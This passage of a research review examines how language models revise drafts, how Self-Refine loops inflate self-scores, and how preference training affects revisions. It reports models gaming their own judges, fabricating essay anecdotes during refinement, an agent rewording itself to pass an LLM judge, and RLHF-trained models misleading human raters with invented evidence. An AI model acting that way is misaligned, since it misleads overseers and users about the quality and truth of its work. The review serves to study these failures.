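That reverses the comparison. The edited essay still concludes that America is not ready, so the reason it gives now counts against its conclusion. The model also deleted "perhaps" and added the condition that the country is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". It added a new claim that the difficult transition would last until production costs fall. The expert's comments might explain some of the additions, but they probably don't explain the reversal.

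In Faigley and Witte's taxonomy, this edit is a macrostructure change because a summary of the essay would have to give a different reason. The edit also introduces an error, because the argument was coherent before and no longer is. The student's sentences contained no grammatical mistake that could have prompted the change.

Other grammar edits did much less harm. Abdulhai and colleagues print GPT-5 mini's versions of an essay by a student who enjoys driving and would not buy a self-driving car. The grammar edit keeps the student's refusal and the opening car accident. The general edit also keeps the refusal but includes a call, absent from the grammar edit, for phased adoption with rigorous testing by regulators and manufacturers.

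Even the milder version, a grammar edit, changes more than grammar. In the second draft, the student assumed that self-driving cars would be electric, while the model's edit reads "if self-driving cars are electric". If the student also assumed this in the first draft, the model changed the claim and probably improved it, since a self-driving car can run on petrol. A change of meaning can be a substantive correction even when it wasn't requested, but a student who asked for help with grammar might not notice it.

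### Separating style from meaning

Embedding distances do not separate these cases, because an embedding reflects style as well as content. The full paraphrase of the sunlight draft would probably score as a bigger change than the corrected figure, as it would in a count of changed words. A large shift is therefore a reason to read the two drafts closely, but the size of the shift does not establish whether the meaning changed.

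The common direction is ambiguous for the same reason. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret it partly as a shift towards supporting self-driving cars, but a model that rewrote 86 essays in one house style would also move them in a common direction, whatever side they took. Principal component analysis could make the effect look more striking, because it picks out the largest differences in the data, and the difference between student prose and model prose may be one of them.

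Abdulhai and colleagues also compared how often each word occurs before and after revision, using a measure that equals zero when the frequencies match. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the "minimal" rewrites with comments averaged 0.57 to 0.62. Those rewrites used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. These results confirm that the models replaced a great deal of wording, but a faithful paraphrase would also score high.

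The missing pronouns are a little more informative. An essay with fewer uses of "I" often contains less personal experience, which some students used as evidence. If a model turns a story about a friend's accident into a general remark about road safety, the text loses information. Pronoun counts alone cannot show how often that happened, because deleting "I think" also lowers the count but leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

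The printed examples show that models sometimes changed an essay's meaning, and they are the main evidence for it. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the essays' conclusions, but they don't report how many of the 86 conclusions changed under each instruction. A direct test would have readers state each essay's position and reasons from the first draft and again from the revision, without knowing who had revised it. Annotators could also apply ArgRewrite's labels to the models' edits and compare the results with those for the students' edits.

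The paper's figures on changed positions come from a separate study in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was about 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote without it. The model largely generated the heavy users' text rather than editing a draft.

### Translations that needed little work

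Translation shows more clearly whether models edit only when needed, because the original text determines what the translation should mean. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) used professional translations of English passages into 54 languages, which human post-editors had then checked. They gave the translations from before that check to six open models from the Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 4 families and told the models to edit each one "if necessary".

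The models changed 87% to 99% of the passages, even though they had explicit permission to leave a translation alone. Human post-editors changed 52% of the passages whose drafts passed a quality filter, and the paper reports a figure of 43% for all passages.

But the amount a model edits is a poor guide to how much worse it makes a draft. Marmonier and colleagues scored the results with an automatic measure of translation errors, on which lower is better. The human first drafts averaged 3.02. The larger Gemma model rewrote more than 90% of them and improved the score slightly, to between 2.76 and 2.90. The two OLMo models rewrote about 98% and scored clearly worse, at 5.07 and 5.73. The measure uses the human post-editors' version as its reference, and they left about half the drafts untouched, so a model should score better if it does the same. That makes Gemma's small gain more impressive,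 though an automatic score can miss a mistake that a bilingual reader would catch.

People were slightly more likely to change very literal translations, while the models were slightly more likely to change freer, more idiomatic ones. These correlations are weak, and for the models they depend on the few passages they left unedited.

In the same experiment, Marmonier and colleagues also asked the models to revise their own translations, producing between two and five successive versions. The wording moved steadily further from the English, but the translations did not reliably improve. In its reasoning mode, the larger Gemma model averaged 3.50 on the error measure for first versions, 3.35 for second versions and 4.10 for fifth versions. The models decided when to stop, so the later averages cover fewer passages and perhaps harder ones. Still, the models rewrote acceptable text in their own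 drafts as well as in other people's.

### Business letters and the wording of the request

A vague instruction can lead a model to add facts as well as reword them. In *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?*, Janssen, Raven and colleagues (2026) had three professional editors, each with over 20 years' experience, rewrite four Dutch business letters. They then gave the letters to ChatGPT with three prompts, the simplest of which asked it to make the text reader-friendly.

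One letter told an employer how to claim maternity benefit for a pregnant employee. ChatGPT's version began "Congratulations on the upcoming expansion of your team", although the team was about to be one person short for at least sixteen weeks. Janssen and colleagues attribute the line to a faulty inference by the model, based on how often texts about pregnancy contain congratulations.

Other errors were more serious and could have harmed the employer. The original letter said to apply between four and two weeks before the leave began, but the new one said to apply no later than four weeks before and also no later than two weeks before. The original explained that certain sick days before the birth would shorten the employee's leave, while the new version said only that illness "may affect" its length. The new letter was also no easier to read. Across all four letters, sentences averaged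 13.5 words in the new versions, 12.4 in the originals and 10.8 in the editors' versions.

Asking for a specific language level worked better. Janssen and colleagues found no factual errors when the prompt asked for B1, a European standard for intermediate language learners. An eight-step prompt modelled on the editors' own routine led to some factual errors, including one about who pays benefits to whom. They suggest that the B1 prompt makes the goal clear, which is simpler language with the same meaning, whereas "reader-friendly" is open to interpretation. Wallace and Hayes's students likewise revised differently once they knew what the task involved.

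The ChatGPT outputs are old for this field, dating from late 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers took one output per letter and prompt. The results therefore show one way light editing can go wrong, but not how often it does so now.

Janssen and colleagues judged the human editors' letters free of errors, but one editor, Ann, left out the advice to agree in advance when the employee will return and for how many hours. She also dropped the statement that sickness before the leave must be related to the pregnancy. Both omissions change the meaning, and the second makes the benefit sound broader than it did in the original. Professional editors evidently change content too when asked to produce a good letter, so a fair comparison has to check their work as strictly as the model's.

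### What "surface edit" can mean

People use "surface edit" to describe what was requested, how much the text changed, or how the edit affected meaning, and one of these does not determine the others. Claude Haiku was asked to correct grammar and kept much of the student's wording, but it reversed the reason for the conclusion. Gemma rewrote almost every translation and, judging by the error measure, made them marginally better.

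Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, points out that changing a single hedge, such as "may" or "suggests", can alter how far a writer commits to a claim. Rudkin accepts that a writer may want to make such a change, but argues that it means reconsidering the argument and should not be treated as an improvement to the prose. By that standard, deleting "perhaps" from the student's conclusion was more than a grammar correction.

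Asking a model only to polish its own draft is therefore a poor safeguard against changes in meaning. To know whether the model made only surface edits, someone has to compare the claims in the two drafts, including the hedges and reasons. The student could do this fairly easily, knowing what the essay was meant to argue. When a model revises its own answer before anyone sees it, the user has no first draft to compare and is much more likely to miss a reversed reason.

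## Drafts refined over many rounds against the model's own score

A developer can have the model compare drafts when no user will. The model scores its draft, rewrites it, scores the new version, and continues as long as the score rises. This loop should catch bad revisions if the score rises only when the text improves. Researchers have tested that condition by collecting a second set of scores, from people or from reference answers, and checking whether both sets rise together.

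### The Self-Refine loop

Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Self-Refine, in 2023. One model plays every part, and no training takes place along the way:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt shows it the draft and asks for feedback. For a reply in a conversation, that might mean comments on how relevant and engaging the reply is, with a score for each.
3. A third prompt shows it the draft and the feedback and asks for a better draft.
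4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback lists nothing more to fix or the rounds run out.

Because the model writes its own feedback, this is still self-revision.

With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the revision loop beat single drafts by 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. The gains were large on tasks scored by which output a judge preferred. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this small gain to the difficulty of spotting mathematical mistakes. The loop helped more in mathematics when the feedback came from an outside source with access to the right answers.

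These figures are out of date, but the question they raise still matters. The feedback might be better on conversation than on mathematics, or a second draft might change things that judges like, such as tone and detail, whether or not the feedback found anything wrong.

### Higher scores for the same mistranslation

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter loop for ten rounds, replacing the old draft with a new one only if the model scored the new one higher. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE translate into English from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian. For the first three models, they also report results on competition mathematics and writing text containing about thirty required words.

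They define self-bias as the amount by which a model overrates its own output:

bias = average of (model's score − true score)

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, so the paper also reports distance skewness. If xᵢ is the gap between the two scores on item i, distance skewness equals 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|, summed over all pairs. It is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 when the model overrates every item by the same amount.

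The model or a human rater scores a translation by listing its errors and subtracting 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. Scores range from 0, for a perfect translation, down to −25.

One Yoruba sentence quotes a researcher who now has "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that used to be diabetic". GPT-4's first translation had "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". It changed the mice to rats, turned their age into their number, and had them developing diabetes when they had in fact lost it. A human rater and GPT-4 both scored the translation −11, which is the total for two major errors and one minor one.

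GPT-4 then refined the sentence twice. On the Faigley and Witte tree, the edits look like this:

| Part of the sentence | First refinement | Second refinement | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At this point" | "Currently" | "Presently" | Surface, meaning-preserving |
| "rats without diabetes" | "healthy rats" | "non-diabetic rats" | Microstructure, then back again |
| "he added" | "he clarified" | "he elaborated" | Microstructure at most |
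| "four rats" for four-month-old mice | Error stays | Error stays | None |
| "have developed diabetes" | Error stays | Error stays | None |

GPT-4 scored its successive drafts −11, −10 and 0, while humans scored them −11, −12 and −11. The first refinement made one clear change of meaning and the second undid it, so the final draft is close to a paraphrase of the first.

The matching scores at the start suggest that GPT-4 had found serious errors somewhere in its first translation, which makes this stranger than a simple failure to notice them. It reworded the sentence, left the errors in and then stopped reporting them. The acceptance rule made this draft permanent, because no later draft could score higher than 0.

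To see how typical this was, a graduate student scored 50 of each model's Yoruba translations before the loop and after ten rounds.

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 to −15.1 | −6.92 to −0.52 | 8.06 to 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 to −21.9 | −2.61 to −0.03 | 19.6 to 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 to −18.3 | −8.92 to −0.72 | 9.62 to 17.6 |

(Gemini's starting averages imply a bias of about 8.4, not the 9.62 that Xu and colleagues report. The increase is large either way.)

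By the end, all three models rated their translations almost perfect, though the student still found the equivalent of three or four major errors per sentence. This check was small, with one rater and 50 sentences, but scores from BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, also showed no real improvement.

The languages do make this a hard test. Xu and colleagues chose them because GPT-4 already translated pairs such as Chinese and English at close to human level, which left little to refine. A model that knows Yoruba this poorly may be unable to tell what is wrong, and its bias is probably smaller in languages it knows well.

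Over repeated revisions, the models made substantive corrections on the required-words task by adding missing words. GPT-3.5 Turbo's drafts included every required word only about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by the fifth round. A model can easily find a missing word when many are missing. GPT-4 began at about 40% and had more trouble because its drafts lacked only a few words each. Both models' progress stalled after the fifth round, and throughout, their estimates of their coverage rose much faster than their actual coverage. This self-bias also grew on the mathematics problems.

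### Where the extra points come from

The refined translations did read better. Xu and colleagues scored them with UniEval, a model that rates text on several qualities, and found that fluency and understandability rose steadily for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. If a model doesn't fully separate accuracy from readability when it scores a draft, smoother drafts will score higher even if every mistake remains.

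In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers asked the three models to paraphrase 100 Yoruba translations from a separate translation system, without asking for improvements. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too harshly. Paraphrasing lowered quality as measured by BLEURT, but the models rated their paraphrases as improvements, and bias rose for all three. The sunlight draft, with every sentence reworded but the three-minute figure uncorrected, would presumably also get a higher score from the model that reworded it.

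But some of the growth in bias comes from keeping whichever draft scores highest, and would occur even if the model had no preference for its own style. Suppose a first draft and ten refinements are equally good, and the model scores them fairly but with random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the eleven scores will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations too high, so the measured bias would climb from zero.

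Xu and colleagues have data that fit this, though they present them as a warning about training. They had three models produce several translations of each sentence and choose the best by their own scores, with no revision. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 with a single translation and 20.9 when it chose among 32. Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5. So part of the amplification in the paper's title would happen with any imperfect scorer that chooses among its own outputs. But selection can't explain the bias in the first drafts, because the loop hadn't rejected anything yet, and the paraphrasing experiment involved no selection.

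### Essays with a judge and an author

Unlike a translation, an essay has no reference to check against and can always be a bit better. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model, the judge, commented on each essay and scored it out of ten, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. They ran five rounds each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because people wrote the starting essays, only the rounds after the first are strictly self-revision.

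The researchers also recruited 23 human raters with a background in the humanities and gave them the same scoring guide the judge used. Three raters scored each essay, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and humans agreed fairly well on the original essays. In later rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Reward hacking usually arises during training, but here it occurred without any.

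Human and GPT-3.5 ratings both kept rising for grammar and punctuation, the one part of the guide where they agreed. Human ratings for style, depth and detail levelled off after one round or declined.

Pan and colleagues print the drafts of two essays, so readers can code the changes by depth. In the GPT-3.5 example, a student founds a choral speaking team, but most members miss practice. The first revision paraphrases nearly every sentence. The second adds some general remarks about leadership. The third is identical to the second, although the prompt included an instruction to edit and not to copy. The judge still lowered the mark for detail from 9 to 7 and the mark for depth from 9 to 8, so its scores are quite noisy.

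The fourth revision says more about leadership and deletes the line reporting that the team reached the top three, which the student had promised it would do. The deletion loses content and is arguably a macrostructure change. The judge's marks for style, depth and detail each rose by one point.

The edits in GPT-4's example are more substantive, but they also do more harm to the essay's accuracy. The original essay gives general advice about happiness. The judge asked for personal examples, so the second revision describes a lonely semester at college, and the third introduces a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer who has "learned to dance in the rain". Neither the semester nor Lisa appears in the original. The judge praised both additions and gave the version with Lisa 10 out of 10 on every item.

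These additions are meaning changes, though probably only microstructure ones, since the essay's message is still that happiness is a state of mind. They are also fabrications, because the essay is for a college application. The scoring guide doesn't cover truth, and each human rater saw only one version, so the raters could not have known that Lisa was added in revision.

### When judge and raters disagree

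GPT-4's judge also gave scores that were too high, but the human scores rose in later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to reward hacking. That is a fair reading because they define reward hacking as a gap between the two sets of scores, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's essays were more faithful to their writers. If human raters score vivid anecdotes as highly as the judge does, invented ones will close the gap.

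The researchers also varied how many previous rounds the judge and the author could see, one or three. The scores diverged when both saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more when both saw three. When one saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each setting, the test could have missed a real gap.

Pan and colleagues think that a judge and an author built on the same model share the same blind spots, so the essay drifts towards something they both overrate. But when they had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays exploited the model's blind spots, this judge should have overrated them too. It seems more likely that the history inflated the scores, perhaps because the judge could see the author acting on its advice. But then a judge with three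 rounds of history should overrate essays regardless of what the author can see, and the experiment found no clear sign of that, so neither explanation fits all the results. Developers may still get more reliable scores from a judge in a fresh session than from one that has followed the whole revision.

### Larger models and accurate feedback

Xu and colleagues tested two possible remedies, one of which was using a larger model. They compared LLaMA2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on the Yoruba task. Bias kept growing in the two smaller models. In the largest, it levelled off after about the fifth round but did not disappear.

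The other was feedback from InstructScore, a separate model that had access to the reference translation. It gave the translating model the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini then improved from round to round, as measured by BLEURT. GPT-4 started from the same mistranslation of the mice sentence. After one round its translation had the right species and medical history, and after two it had "4-month-old mice". The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1.

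So GPT-4 was already able to repair the sentence. However, this result is a best case for guided revision, because InstructScore must compare the draft with a correct translation, and a user who had one wouldn't need the model to translate.

Training a model to judge may be more practical. *Remedy-R* (2025) describes a model trained to evaluate translations by reasoning about them, but not to edit them. When this model critiqued and revised translations without outside feedback, the translations steadily improved. Self-scoring can therefore work, though this model had learned to score from something other than its own judgments.

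### The loop on newer models

The closest repeat with newer models is *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* by Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They had nine models, including GPT-5.2, translate fiction and revise their translations for up to four rounds. With one prompt, they asked only for a better translation. With another, they had the model list errors before revising, as in Self-Refine, but each new draft replaced the old one regardless of its score. Professional translators then marked more than a million translated words from four models in seven language pairs.

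The table shows how their marks changed after revision. The first figure in each cell is for the simple prompt, and the second is for listing errors first.

| Model | Accuracy of first draft | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.8 | +3.0 / +4.4 | +4.5 / +3.0 | +3.7 / +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9 | −0.6 / −0.4 | +1.6 / +0.3 | +6.6 / +1.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.8 | −2.3 / −1.5 | +2.2 / +2.6 | +4.6 / +2.0 |
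| GPT-5.2 | 77.5 | −1.2 / −0.6 | +0.7 / +1.5 | +6.5 / +5.0 |

Unlike the Yoruba translations, these did get better in the eyes of human raters. GPT-5.2's overall mark rose by 5.6 points with the simple prompt and 5.5 with the error list. But the three models with the more accurate first drafts gained in style, terminology and fluency while losing a little accuracy. Only GPT-OSS-120B, which had far more errors to find, became more accurate. (Terminology blurs the line slightly, because replacing a wrong term with the right one can be a substantive correction.)

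Listing errors first raised accuracy scores for all four models, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that the feedback step has some effect. A longer routine of research, drafting, refinement and proofreading lowered every model's overall score, by 7.2 points for GPT-5.2.

The results for accuracy were better in a separate comparison, in which translators read DeepSeek-V3's first and final versions side by side without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the final version for fluency in 78 of 80 cases and for accuracy in 51 of 67. Nearly all of the accuracy advantage came from Spanish (37 of 40), while German was split almost evenly (14 of 27). The Spanish revisions may have fixed more errors, or their smoother prose may have made them seem more accurate.

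Tan and colleagues also checked whether the models changed the words they had translated with the least confidence, as a human editor might. The models did not. DeepSeek-V3's confidence predicted which words it would change no better than chance. Its revisions became more probable as text in the target language but less probable as translations of the source. This is what one would expect from a model rewriting towards its usual style, though low confidence is only a rough guide to where the errors are, because a model can also be confident and wrong.

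The loop still does harm on problems with a single right answer. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one round of Self-Refine on number puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics. Average accuracy fell from 30% to 25% for GPT-4o-mini, from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1, but rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o. They were promoting a rival method, in which the model first writes an abstract description of the problem, so they had little reason to get the best out of Self-Refine. But they report answers gained and lost separately, which most studies don't.

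In their results for Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, the effect of refinement depended heavily on the model's initial accuracy. GPT-4o solved 17% at first. Refinement repaired a third of its wrong answers and broke 65% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose to 34%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 85% at first. Refinement also repaired a third of its wrong answers and broke only 45% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell to 52%. The accuracy formula explains the difference, because at the same repair rate, a model that starts with more right answers must break a smaller share of them to avoid losing accuracy.

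Long runs of vague requests do no better on code. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, for twelve turns, asking for an improvement at each turn after the first. The stronger models' code passed its tests most often on the first turn, and pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The programs kept growing, but their meaning changed little. The design exaggerates the damage, because after the first turn the models saw only their latest output and not the original task. The models also didn't score their own drafts, so these runs show what repeated rewriting does without even a biased check.

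In newer systems that rely on a model's score, small changes in wording can still change the score substantially. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly modified itself to pass an LLM judge's evaluation. One edit that matched the judge's phrasing but made no real change raised the measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%.

The same thing happens when developers train a model on its own score instead of using the score to choose drafts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small model learned from its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the researchers kept the method and data but rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the inflated approval disappeared and accuracy rose by about three points.

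## What preference training rewards in a revision

Preference training rewards the answers that human raters choose. Raters can approve of errors, though a wrong answer should win their approval less easily than that of a model judging its own work. Their mistakes may be why models polish drafts that need correcting. This explanation assumes that raters notice style more easily than truth, that reward models learn to score what raters notice, and that language models trained on those scores also favor style when they revise. Researchers have a good deal of evidence about raters and reward models, but very little about revision.

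### How a polished error can win

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. If R is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

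The formula gives two responses with equal rewards a 50% chance each of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts R until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made. Truth isn't a term in the formula, so it affects R only through its effect on those choices.

Suppose a reward model has learned to add 1 point for a correct travel time in the sunlight draft and 1.5 points for polished presentation.

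| Revision | Points for truth | Points for polish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" becomes "8", nothing else changes | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Smooth paraphrase with a heading, still three minutes | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Smooth paraphrase with a heading, eight minutes | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The polished error scores half a point higher than the plain correction, so the formula predicts that raters will prefer it 62% of the time. The low weight on truth may only mean that raters often don't check the figure, not that they care more about style. Given two equally polished revisions, they would choose the correct one 73% of the time, the same rate as if they checked the figure in 46% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest.

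Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers commonly add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum under that penalty, training multiplies the odds of one output against another by e^(difference in reward / β). Suppose β = 0.1 and a polished error scores half a point higher than a plain correction. A model that began equally likely to write either would end up writing the error about 148 times as often. Real training stops short of this optimum, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference training greatly amplifies a slight tilt towards length in the data.

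However, the polished correction scores highest. Its one-point lead over the polished error multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so the trained model would write it more often than the polished error even if it had at first written it only once for every thousand polished errors. A reward that overvalues style therefore doesn't teach a model to leave errors in place if the model sometimes finds the correction. The problem is more likely to be what carries over to new drafts. The model can add a heading to almost any text, but changing "3" to "8" corrects only this one, so to correct the next draft it has to have learned to check for errors.

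### What raters notice

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Before rating, participants scored the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness. But among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher.

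Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been partly right, since half the answers had about 57 words or fewer and a longer answer can hold more information. The study didn't measure whether the answers were true.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in model outputs while another group rated overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

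People comparing a document with its revision may dislike some things that earn points in a first answer. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's edits were correct most often, but it inserted so much text that users rated its documents lower. Heavy insertion reduced preference for all the models tested, even when the insertions were correct. So raters don't reward every kind of elaboration, but correctness didn't decide their preferences in this study.

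### What reward models learn from them

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models respond to style itself, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The study covered four reward models and three general models as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

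The reward models favoured the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Human raters also liked lists, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with it more than half the time. Overall, the five features had a mild negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

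The likely explanation is in the training data. When only one of two answers used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These features often accompany useful content in ordinary answers, so a reward model can learn to score the features even without the content. Reward models may therefore not simply copy human taste, since people mildly disliked the padding when it added no content.

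Vagueness is a particular worry in revision. A model could replace an incorrect "about 3 minutes" with "a relatively short time", which removes the error but no longer answers the question. A reward model that favours vague claims might score that as an improvement.

Reward models also tend to score confident wording higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a leading benchmark. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer cut the models' accuracy at picking it over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Deleting the "perhaps" from the student's essay on self-driving cars would probably have raised its score, whether or not the stronger claim was justified.

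The oldest reward model in the test favored long answers to school mathematics problems, but several newer ones penalized them. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and overcorrected, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Which surface edits training rewards therefore depends on the reward model, and a language model trained against a newer one might revise by cutting.

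Developers are still working on reward models' biases toward length and formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on real votes in which people chose an answer over a much longer one with at least as much formatting. Such votes also show that length and formatting don't always decide people's choices. But these studies measure the reward, and Fein and colleagues note that they did not examine how much language models pick up these biases in training.

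### Winning approval without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on that question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) They measured how often people approved a model's answers and how often those answers were correct, before and after training.

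In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters had three minutes per question, far too little time to read the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program for a competition-style problem. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

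For the reading questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two separate runs. One used a general reward model fitted to votes from the comparison website Chatbot Arena, and the other used a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward wasn't learned from human preferences, but in a pilot study, people had mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

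| Training reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions or fewer correct answers can't explain the increase in that column.

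After preference training, a model's wrong answers were harder to catch. Before training, it might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read but could pass every test a rater wrote. In Faigley and Witte's taxonomy, an invented statistic is a meaning change, so this training rewarded more than polish.

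When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. This control suggests that the reward, rather than the training method alone, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the reward in that study was unrealistically bad. They found in the code that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the opening, which in about 88% of training examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could gain reward only by making its answers sound correct.

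A rerun of the setting with the general reward model used Llama 3.1, the full passage for both models and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 36% to about 70% as the reward increased. When the passages were cut again but the other changes were kept, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then it did not fall as the reward rose, so the original result seems fragile. The rerun covered one of the three settings and used no human raters.

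The original researchers replied that hiding the passage imitates real raters, who can't check a long document in a few minutes. That is true of some rating work, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. Because of this dispute, the 2024 figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary preference training does. Still, the experiments together fit the worked example well. Training made answers more accurate when the reward could detect accuracy, and more persuasive when it couldn't.

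### When the reward can register truth

Preference data can teach correctness when raters can check it. A rater who knows the subject will reject a wrong capital city or a program that crashes, and the reward model can learn from that. Much recent training also includes a stage in which a program checks answers by running tests or comparing them with known solutions. Liu and colleagues point out that such checking depends on an accessible right answer, which most essays and research reports lack.

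Developers typically start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. They then use preference training, often direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B made more factually supported claims after DPO than before, and also refused more often. A further stage with checkable rewards raised the share of claims that were supported. Across these stages, the results don't show a simple trade of truth for style.

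Post-training can make models give far more confident wrong answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models 22,267 factual questions before and after all their post-training. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers, defined as those with an average probability of at least 95% per token. In Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. The chat format accounts for part of the increase, but with plain prompts the post-trained versions of three models still made 4 to 14 times as many such errors. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both contributed.

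This suggests another way training could weaken self-revision. A model that treats its wrong answer as nearly certain is unlikely to change it on a second pass, regardless of which writing style it favors. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies, including a second turn in which the model corrected itself, and none removed more than about 8% of the confident errors. Repeated self-correction also damaged correct answers. Showing that training caused the failed corrections would require comparing them with the corrections a model makes before training.

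### The missing before-and-after test

No published experiment appears to make that comparison for drafts and sort the edits by depth and correctness. The claim that preference training makes models polish when they revise is plausible but untested. GPT-5.2's translations gained style and lost a little accuracy, which fits the claim, but nobody ran the same test on an earlier version of the model.

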